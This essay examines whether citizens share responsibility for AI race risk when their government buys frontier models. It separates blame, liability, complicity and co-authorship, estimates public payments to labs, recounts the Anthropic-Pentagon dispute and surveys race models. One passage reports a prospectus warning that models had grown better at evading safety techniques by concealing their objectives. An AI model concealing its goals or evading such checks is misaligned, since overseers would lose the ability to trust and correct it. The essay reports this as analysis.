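# Citizens' shared responsibility when their state buys frontier AI

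## What it means to share responsibility for a state's act

Citizens of a democracy pay for what their government does, elect some of the people who do it and live with the results. Political philosophers have long asked, mostly about wars and reparations, whether this makes citizens responsible when their government does wrong. The same question comes up when a government buys artificial intelligence from companies whose competition may endanger everyone.

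A nurse in Ohio who pays federal income tax helps fund what federal agencies buy. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. For 27 months from 1 October 2026, agencies can use OpenAI's models at half price, with no access fee, minimum order or commitment to spend. The offer includes GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments are also eligible, so the nurse's city can order on the same terms as a federal department.

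The nurse did not negotiate the agreement and has probably never heard of it. She paid her taxes, as the law required. She may have voted, for the winning side or against it. The government spent none of her money by signing the agreement, but it spends a tiny part of it when a federal employee puts a question to the model. If she has any responsibility for what OpenAI does with the revenue, it is the kind that Hannah Arendt called "this vicarious responsibility for things we have not done". Rothberg quotes that phrase in *The Implicated Subject* and rightly complains that the vocabulary for indirect involvement in harm is underdeveloped. In everyday English, "responsible" covers at least four different claims, and the nurse could accept one of them and reject the rest.

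### Frontier labs and race risk

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that develops the most capable general AI models. A model is general if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "general-purpose". Race risk is the added chance of catastrophe from labs or states competing to build more capable AI sooner.

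An economic model shows why the word "added" matters. The first lab to arrive gains commercial leadership, while a catastrophe would ruin every lab, so each lab gets the whole gain from its own speed but counts only part of the danger. Gan (2026) models this for three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule on pace, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. Race risk is the difference, about 71 percentage points. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model illustrates a mechanism and does not measure the real danger.

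Estimates of the danger rest mostly on expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures against AI risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction. States can join this competition as well as buy AI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

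### Four claims in one word

"We are responsible" can mean that we are to blame. A person has blame-responsibility for an outcome when they can rightly be criticised for it because they were at fault. For example, a driver who runs into a parked car while reading a text message is to blame for the damage. She also owes the owner for the repair, and paying settles that debt but doesn't remove the blame.

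The claim may instead be that we have task-responsibility, also called liability, which means we owe a share of the work or cost of putting something right, whether or not we were at fault. Suppose the owners of a block of flats vote down a roof repair and a tile then falls on somebody's car. The one owner who voted for the repair pays her share along with the others, though nobody can fairly criticise her. Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and Responsibility for State Injustices*, notes that David Miller's "remedial responsibility", Anna Stilz's "task-responsibility" and Avia Pasternak's "liability-responsibility" are more or less the same thing, and that all three writers distinguish it from the responsibility that justifies praise and blame. Jubb gives the example of institutional racism in the British police. He thinks British citizens have a duty that foreigners lack to help end it and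 repair the damage, whether or not those citizens caused it.

A different claim is that we are accessories. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. An accessory is someone who is complicit in an act that another person is mainly responsible for carrying out. A woman who hands her drunk brother the car keys is an accessory to his drunk driving. If he gets home without hitting anything, there is no damage to compensate for, but she still deserves criticism for helping him do wrong.

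Alex Zakaras, whose position Nili (2025) discusses in *Beyond the Law's Reach?*, thinks that citizens are usually complicit in their elected government's injustices, even though the law forces them to pay the taxes that fund it. He argues that coerced accomplices are culpable when they fail to take opportunities to oppose the injustice that would require little sacrifice. The fault lies in neglecting those opportunities, not in paying taxes, so a citizen who took every one of them might be complicit without being to blame.

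Finally, "we are responsible" can mean that the act was ours. A co-author of an act is someone whose will counts as one of its sources, which makes the act partly theirs. A second violinist in an amateur orchestra may dislike the symphony the members chose, but if she plays it with them, she can truthfully say "we performed it". Her co-authorship involves no blame, complicity or liability to pay, because nobody did anything wrong.

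When a group does commit a wrong, its co-authors may owe compensation without being blameworthy. In 2003 Spain's government joined the United States and Britain in the war against Iraq, although polls found that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected the decision. Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2024), uses the case to show how far Pasternak's view reaches. On this view, Spaniards who voted and generally obeyed the law would be co-authors of the war, even if they had voted for the opposition and marched in protest. The state could charge them for compensation, though they would not be blameworthy. Schwenkenbecher thinks many people will find this unjust, but she also sees a strength in the view because it explains why citizens cannot easily opt out.

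The charge that the nurse is an accessory is easy to confuse with the charge that she is a co-author, because both start from the same tax payment. Calling her an accessory means that she helped someone else, the state, make the purchase, whereas calling her a co-author means that the purchase was partly her own doing.

### The chain from citizen to risk

The nurse neither builds AI models nor buys them for the government. This contract can make her responsible for race risk only through her relation to the state, the state's payment to the lab, and the lab's contribution to the risk. Responsibility can fail to carry over at any of these steps.

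If every frontier lab came under a binding rule on pace, buying from one of them would no longer feed a race, though it might be objectionable on other grounds. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on pace.

The middle link might break because the purchase does too little for the lab. An earlier GSA agreement (2025) offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each, which buys very little computing power. But a state can give a lab more than money. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts from July 2025 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build prototypes for the US military and advise it on AI strategy. The Pentagon hoped that the exchange would lead to "iterative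 refinement of frontier AI models". A state can also object to being a customer even when its purchases make no difference. When President Biden banned imports of Russian oil in 2022, other buyers remained and the ban could not have stopped the war. Nili reads the ban's immediate aim as avoiding complicity. Biden said that the United States would not "be part of subsidizing Putin's war".

Citizens do not seem to share responsibility for some of the wrongs their officials commit. Jubb gives the example of the sale of public honours, for which the people involved owe an apology and compensation, but the population at large does not. If an official steered an AI contract to a lab in return for a bribe, the nurse could make much the same argument about the contract.

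The argument fails if any link fails. If a purchase did nothing to increase race risk, it gives the nurse no share of responsibility for that risk, however closely she is connected to her government. Because every link must hold, anyone should be less confident in the conclusion than in the individual links. Someone who gives the first link a 70 per cent chance of holding, and each later link a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

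Only the argument based on the purchase fails. The nurse might pay for ChatGPT herself, which ties her directly to the lab. She might also share responsibility for her government's failure to regulate the AI race, which would exist even if the government had never bought an AI product.

### Three accounts of the tie between citizen and state

Most of the philosophical work concerns the link between citizen and state, and three especially detailed accounts base that link on contribution, authorization and participation, respectively. Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* argues that citizens help bring about what their representatives do, by voting and by failing to object, so complicity is a constant risk of democratic citizenship. Anna Stilz, on Jubb's reading, holds that citizens authorize a state that protects their basic rights and therefore take on its liabilities. Avia Pasternak's *Responsible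 Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) argues that citizens who willingly orient themselves around their state's authority take part in a vast collective action that produces its policies, and so owe a share of the remedy when those policies are wrongful.

These accounts do not automatically extend to a software contract. Reparations go to people whom a state has already harmed, but race risk is a chance of harm, and there may be nobody to compensate until the catastrophe happens. Bearing a share of the responsibility would then have to mean helping to prevent the harm, perhaps by paying for independent safety testing or pressing the government to attach conditions to its contracts. Someone could accept that citizens owe reparations for an unjust war and still doubt that they owe help with prevention.

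### The order of the judgement

It helps to take the questions in the order in which the answers depend on one another:

1. What does the money do? Find out whether the purchase gives a lab more means to race, or more reason to.
2. Is the state party to a wrong? This requires that the lab's racing be wrong, and that buying from the lab make the buyer complicit in it.
3. What ties the citizen to the purchase? Candidates include contribution, authorization, participation, benefit and residence. Ask of each which of the four kinds of responsibility it could support.
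4. Is this particular taxpayer excused? Coercion, ignorance and the lack of a vote are the obvious grounds.

Excuses come last because a person needs one only when there is a charge to answer. If the purchase turns out to contribute nothing to the race, the nurse needs no excuse. People who begin by objecting that she had no choice about her taxes have often accepted the first three steps without noticing.

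### From "must help pay" to "is guilty"

The most common error in this area is to infer blame from task-responsibility, as in "Taxpayers will have to pay for the damage, so taxpayers are guilty." One way to test such a sentence is to add "through no fault of their own" after the part about paying. "Taxpayers will have to pay for the damage, through no fault of their own" makes sense, so the claim of guilt needs a separate reason, which is missing here.

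"Responsible" can mean "liable for a share of the cost" or "at fault", and using one word for both makes it harder to notice a shift between them. The argument "Citizens are responsible for what their state buys, and whoever is responsible for a catastrophe deserves condemnation" fails if the word keeps either meaning throughout. If it means "liable for a share of the cost", the second claim is false, because the owner who voted for the roof repair can owe a share of the cost without deserving condemnation. If it means "at fault", the first claim assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

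Research findings are easy to misread in the same way. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, including governments. The study defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The finding is therefore not evidence that governments are already to blame for race risk.

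People also make the opposite mistake when they say, "I voted against this government, so I owe nothing for what it buys." They treat a defence against blame as if it also exempted them from paying. On Pasternak's account, a Spaniard who had opposed the Iraq war from the start could have a complete defence against blame and still owe a share of the compensation.

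## How much government purchases contribute to the frontier labs

When a federal employee uses a frontier model at work, the government pays the lab, and the lab pays for the chips and electricity used to produce the answer. The lab can spend what remains on building its next model. The money from a purchase adds to race risk only if it leaves the lab with more to spend on developing AI faster than it would otherwise have had.

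A government purchase contributes to a lab roughly what the government actually pays, minus the cost of serving the government and any profit the lab would have made by serving somebody else instead. The contract's headline value is a poor guide to this amount.

Suppose a government pays a lab $100 million a year, and the lab spends $50 million running the models that the government uses, leaving $50 million. If the lab is short of computing power, other customers are waiting. If they would buy four-fifths of the computing power the government uses, at the same price, the lab could make $40 million from them after running costs. The government's purchases would then add only $10 million.

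These figures are invented, but the shortage was real. Customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power by about June 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Discounts shrink the contribution further. In the example, a government that paid half price would leave the lab with no surplus, and OpenAI has offered federal agencies half price since October 2026.

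### What the US government has committed to spend

A contract ceiling is the most a government may pay under a contract. Obligated funds are the money it has legally committed to pay. The gap can be very large because many contracts let an agency place orders as needed, and it may place few.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, totals the federal contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For 2024, it reports $675 million in obligated funds and a potential value of $4.6 billion, which is what the contracts would be worth if the government used them in full. For 2026, it reports $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion.

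The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in the 2026 count and 98.9 per cent of the potential value. Its share of the obligated funds might be quite different, so this percentage does not measure the military share of federal AI spending.

A month later the same researchers gave a different starting figure. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that obligated funds rose by 966 per cent, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. That rise is actually more than 1,900 per cent, whereas a rise from $675 million to $7.2 billion is about 967 per cent. The May report gives $355 million as the potential value of contracts in 2022, so the researchers probably copied the wrong number. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) uses $675 million again.

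None of these sums is annual. The newest batch of contracts runs from September 2023 to March 2026, about 30 months. Spread evenly over that time, $7.2 billion comes to $2.9 billion a year.

The true rate may be a little lower, because the totals seem to include earlier contracts. The researchers collected 489 contracts for their 2024 report, yet they credit the Defense Department alone with 657 by then, which is possible only if they added the new contracts to the old ones. If the $7.2 billion likewise includes the earlier $675 million, the newer contracts account for about $6.5 billion, or $2.6 billion a year.

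Little of this money seems to go directly to frontier labs. Large, established firms dominate the total contract value. Dawson and colleagues give Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as examples, none of which is a frontier lab. Palantir, for instance, sells data software, and Booz Allen is a consulting firm.

Some of the money reaches the labs indirectly. The government buys products that incorporate Claude, Anthropic's main model, from defence contractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The researchers' search would also miss a frontier model that an agency bought through a cloud-computing contract whose description didn't mention AI. We therefore cannot determine from the Brookings totals exactly what the labs earn from the government, but the totals do show that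 federal AI spending differs from federal payments to frontier labs.

### The Pentagon's contracts with the labs

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and office use. It obligated just under $2 million of that at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*.

The following month the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with ceilings of $200 million each. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, the companies were to compete for task orders, which are specific jobs under a broader contract. A company could therefore earn only a fraction of its $200 million ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than 1 per cent of the $91.8 billion in potential value.

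The Pentagon could obligate more than the initial $2 million as the work went on. Unless it later changed the ceiling, its total payments to OpenAI under the June contract could be anything up to $200 million. That range is too wide to support a confident claim about how much taxpayers gave the company. Records of later obligations and payments under the same contract would give a firmer number, though some military spending is secret.

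The GSA's half-price deal with OpenAI has no guaranteed value, so its contribution to the company depends entirely on how much federal employees use the models.

### Cost per taxpayer

For a rough calculation, assume that 150 million people pay US federal income tax and that they share the cost equally.

| Sum | What it measures | Per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| $91.8 billion | Potential value of federal AI contracts | $612 |
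| $7.2 billion | Funds obligated under those contracts | $48 |
| $800 million | Combined ceilings of the July 2025 awards to four labs | $5.33 |
| Just under $2 million | Funds obligated to OpenAI when it won its June 2025 contract | About 1 cent |

These totals cover several years. They also don't account for company taxes and government borrowing, which pay for part of federal spending, or for the fact that people with high incomes pay much more tax than the nurse in Ohio.

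The $91.8 billion figure is a total of ceilings, not payments, and the government had obligated only $7.2 billion. Someone who used the larger figure to tell the nurse, "You have given the AI labs $612," would be giving a number almost 13 times too high, even if the labs had received all the obligated money.

The revised claim "You have given the AI labs $48" would still be wrong, because it counts every AI contract as money for frontier labs. Most of the $48 could be for a consulting firm's work on a logistics system, or for software that finds faults in aircraft engines. Readers can catch both mistakes by checking whether the government has committed to pay the amount, and to whom.

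Cost per taxpayer measures the burden on a citizen, but two countries with the same cost per taxpayer can contribute very different amounts to the AI race, so measuring their contributions also requires looking at the lab's income. Anthropic expected to earn more than $500 million a year from the public sector in 2026. If US federal taxpayers supplied $500 million of this, it would cost them $3.33 each. In a country with 5 million taxpayers, such as Denmark, the same $3.33 each would bring Anthropic less than $17 million.

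### Public money as a share of a lab's revenue

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate passed $19 billion in early March 2026, up from $9 billion in late 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef as annual revenue surges* (2026). Public-sector revenue of $500 million would be about 2.6 per cent of $19 billion.

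This compares a forecast for the whole of 2026 with a figure from March that soon went out of date because the company was growing so fast. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the run rate was $81 billion by November. The $500 million forecast is 0.6 per cent of that, or a little over two days' revenue. Public-sector sales may have outgrown the forecast too, but they would have had to quadruple to keep their March share.

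OpenAI's 2025 figures give a similar result. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million contract ceiling was 2 per cent of the company's claimed annual revenue of $10 billion. The $2 million that the Pentagon had obligated was 0.02 per cent of that revenue.

Labs also spend money raised from investors, so even the government's share of their revenue overstates its share of the race's funding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's public share sale, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. The company had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and an extra $500 million a year would cover only a small part of that.

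These shares are small because Anthropic and OpenAI sell so much to businesses and the public. A lab with fewer commercial customers could depend much more on the state, so a taxpayer whose government bought mainly from such a lab would need to redo the calculation.

### What happened when the government tried to stop buying

In early 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, which gives us a rough test of whether a leading lab needs public money. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

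On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to guard against sabotage of sensitive military systems. Within days, departments including the Treasury had removed Claude or blocked access to it.

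Anthropic's executives told the court that they expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, and that hundreds of millions more from Pentagon work might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They also feared that the full set of measures would reduce revenue in 2026 by several billion dollars. That figure includes business with defence contractors, so it doesn't measure what the government itself was paying. The executives had a reason to stress the damage, since they were asking a judge to stop it, but the government offered no evidence to rebut their estimates.

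Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $19 billion in early March to $47 billion by about June and $81 billion by November. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth slowed in that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of some Claude models and to stronger competition, especially from OpenAI. Neither cause has much to do with the loss of federal work.

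#### The court cases

The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it.

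In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt the model's reliability in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California ruling remained in force.

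On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to.

#### How much the test can tell us

Judge Lin suspended the full ban after only 27 days. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and in April news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic probably kept much of its government revenue, so its growth doesn't show how a lab would do without any.

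Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but nobody can observe what it would have earned. In June of that year, the Commerce Department separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

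A more basic problem for assessing race risk is that the government was trying to stop buying from Anthropic, not from frontier labs altogether. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. If a lost contract moves to a rival, the labs as a group have as much money to race with as before.

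Anthropic's revenue figures are better evidence than the episode itself that the lab does not need the government's money. Between March and November, its revenue run rate rose by $62 billion, which is 124 times the $500 million a year it had expected from the public sector. It could have lost every public customer and still quadrupled its revenue.

Even money that a lab doesn't need buys some computing power, though, and when the possible harm is enormous, a small effect on its probability matters. Suppose all US public purchases from frontier labs raised the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people by one hundredth of a percentage point. That would be 100 expected deaths, which is serious for a government, but divided among 150 million taxpayers it is less than a millionth of a death each. The hundredth of a percentage point is invented, and the real effect could be much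 smaller, especially if other customers would have taken the government's place.

### What a government gives a lab besides money

A contract with a high ceiling can influence a lab even if the government ends up paying little, because it suggests that a large customer intends to buy more. OpenAI and xAI evidently expected more than one contract. OpenAI launched "OpenAI for Government", an initiative to coordinate its public-sector work, when it won its June 2025 contract, and xAI announced "Grok for Government" alongside its own award the following month.

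It is less clear that these purchases speed up the race. Labs already have so many commercial customers that computing power has been scarce, and investors hardly need a Pentagon contract to show that people will pay for AI. Government demand may affect which products a lab builds, partly through contract terms, more than how quickly it builds more capable models.

Selling to a government can also reassure a lab's other customers. The dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence of the opposite effect, that conflict with a government can worry them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about dealing with it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases, decide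 against them or demand extra contractual protection regardless of how the litigation ended.

But these customers were reacting to an official accusation that Anthropic endangered national security, and to a threat against companies that dealt with it. A lab would lose fewer customers if the government simply bought from a competitor. The inquiries therefore make an ordinary government contract look more important to a lab's reputation than it is, and the growth in Anthropic's revenue suggests that few of the worried customers left for good.

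Access to classified work is harder to replace. Anthropic waited 18 months for the security clearance that allowed it to support classified projects, and no commercial customer could have granted that clearance. A lab with clearance can sell to intelligence agencies and their contractors.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic learned little from classified work that could help it improve its models, even though such work may include difficult tasks that a lab would not get elsewhere. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, could not change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and did not run the Pentagon's tests. It could respond to feedback and requests, which may have been useful, but it was not collecting military data to train on. Other labs may have different arrangements.

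Finally, a government that uses a lab's models may come to depend on them. Three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled the company to supply it. A government that depends on the labs has a reason to keep them improving, and it might hesitate to limit the pace of AI development if that would slow its own suppliers.

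If dependence on the labs makes officials reluctant to restrict them, that could matter more than the revenue, because a binding limit on pace would do the most to reduce race risk in Gan's model. The evidence for this effect is thin. The government was willing to ban Anthropic from federal work and, a few months later, to restrict two of its best models, so dependence did not make officials lenient with the company. If the effect exists, it has little to do with price, since an agency can come to rely on a model it bought for $1.

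## Whether the purchase makes the state party to a wrong

A government that helps pay for something is complicit only if the thing is wrong. If the labs wrong nobody by racing, a government that buys their models is an ordinary customer, and the nurse in Ohio has no wrong to share in. But the catastrophe has not happened, and a lab that rushes out a dangerous model and gets lucky leaves everyone as healthy as before, so it is hard to say whom it has wronged.

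### Putting people at risk

Suppose a stranger loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun clicks, the stranger leaves, and the man never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks the stranger did something terrible. But people also put one another at risk when they drive to work or light a gas stove, and few object. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference.

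Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory of rights centres on harm itself. In an example from *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a man flips a light switch at home, as he does every evening, and by a freak coincidence this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that he infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, though he was not to blame. She is more doubtful that people also have a claim against merely being put at risk, since a claim against every risk would forbid most ordinary activities. If she is right to doubt it, a lab that races and by luck harms nobody may have been reckless without infringing anyone's claim.

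Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk harms them even if no injury follows. Suppose two workers stay healthy all their lives, but one breathed asbestos for a year because her employer lied about the dust. On Finkelstein's view, the employer made that worker worse off, because people have an interest in not being in danger. The risk from an AI race would then be harming people now. A critic can reply that the worker lost nothing she would ever have noticed. The view also implies that every driver slightly harms every pedestrian nearby, so it needs an account of which risks are justified.

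John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that the wrong in imposing a risk on people is that it reduces their freedom. He compares it to hiding a trap on one of the paths through a wood, which leaves walkers with one fewer safe path even if nobody ever steps in it. The comparison fits the risk from an AI race unusually well, because people can't move away from a global catastrophe as they can from a chemical plant.

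In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because pedestrians are put at risk by other people's cars but also benefit from ambulances, buses and stocked supermarkets.

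Hansson's test is the easiest to apply to the labs. A farmer in Malawi would face much the same danger from a global AI catastrophe as an OpenAI shareholder in San Francisco. She has no vote in the United States and owns no shares, but she might benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover. Slower development would also bring her those medicines, but later, so the benefit of getting them sooner has to justify the risk of racing. In Gan's scenario, racing ends the takeoff period 51 months sooner and adds 71 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which is a very bad trade-off for the farmer. If racing added only a one-in-a-million chance, she might well accept it, particularly if she were ill.

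Thomson's doubts matter less here than they appear to, because someone who shares them can still think it reckless to impose a large risk for a small benefit, and recklessness is enough to make those who help open to criticism. On all four views, much depends on how large the risk is and what people get in return, and calling something a race doesn't establish either.

### How competition can lower safety

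Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the classic model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level the team chose.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − d. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − d > s(1 − e), that is, if s > d/e. So d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to lower its own safety and overtake.

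With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can rise when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

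The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety can handle, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the firms hold back out of self-interest. In between, racing and pausing are both stable, so each firm may do whichever it expects the other to do.

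This makes it harder for a lab to say that competition left it no choice. In the middle range, mutual restraint would also have held if the firms had expected it of each other. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also counted bystanders' losses, they would have more reason to hold back. Ignoring those losses is what makes it objectionable to gamble with bystanders' lives.

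In Gan's model, the wish to arrive first can make a lab much less willing to wait. Gan asks how much waiting another month must reduce the danger of a catastrophe before a lab agrees to do it. With no contest for the market, a lab in the baseline case would wait for a reduction of 0.0075 in cumulative hazard. With the contest, it would require a reduction of 0.083, about 11 times as much. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these numbers show what it would take to explain such a race and do not measure how real labs behave.

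There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a game may not behave like a company's board, but the result casts doubt on the idea that labs would cut corners only if they misjudged the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because legal liability and customers' demand for reliable products can push companies to be safer.

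### What the labs say about the danger

The labs can hardly claim not to know the risks. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind the biological risks. Earlier that year, in an essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described AI companies themselves as the "next tier of risk", after authoritarian governments.

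Anthropic went further in its October 2026 prospectus, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. The company also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

A prospectus is unusual evidence of danger because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for keeping quiet. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the danger and mentioning existential risk only briefly, although its length might lead one to suspect exaggeration.

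Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, distrusts the labs' warnings. She told The Intercept that the labs have offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and favour dangers that suit them, such as an arms race or speculative "existential" threats. Her objection weakens the warnings as evidence that the danger is real. It does much less to excuse a lab whose leaders believe the warnings, because people shouldn't do what they think endangers others, even if they turn out to be mistaken.

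Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The stranger with the revolver took a chance of one in six, or about 17 per cent. The comparison is inexact because Amodei's figure covers the risk from AI as a whole, not just the part that racing adds or the smaller part that Anthropic adds. But someone who gives such a figure and races anyway needs a very good reason.

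#### The case for a careful leader

The labs argue that if a careful lab slowed down, less careful ones would overtake it, so a lead for the careful lab makes everyone safer. Amodei has named China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and he fears what an authoritarian government would do with it. Anthropic can also point to its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

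The Armstrong model supports part of this argument, because a leader with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. But a bigger lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development to let safety research catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. A leader that develops AI as fast as it can because its rivals are close behind is not using its lead for safety.

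In Gan's model, one lab's restraint still reduces the risk, though by less than a rule that bound every lab. When a single lab slows to the pace such a rule would set, its rivals slow part of the way too. But Gan gives every lab the same fixed safety effort, so the model cannot test whether it matters which lab leads.

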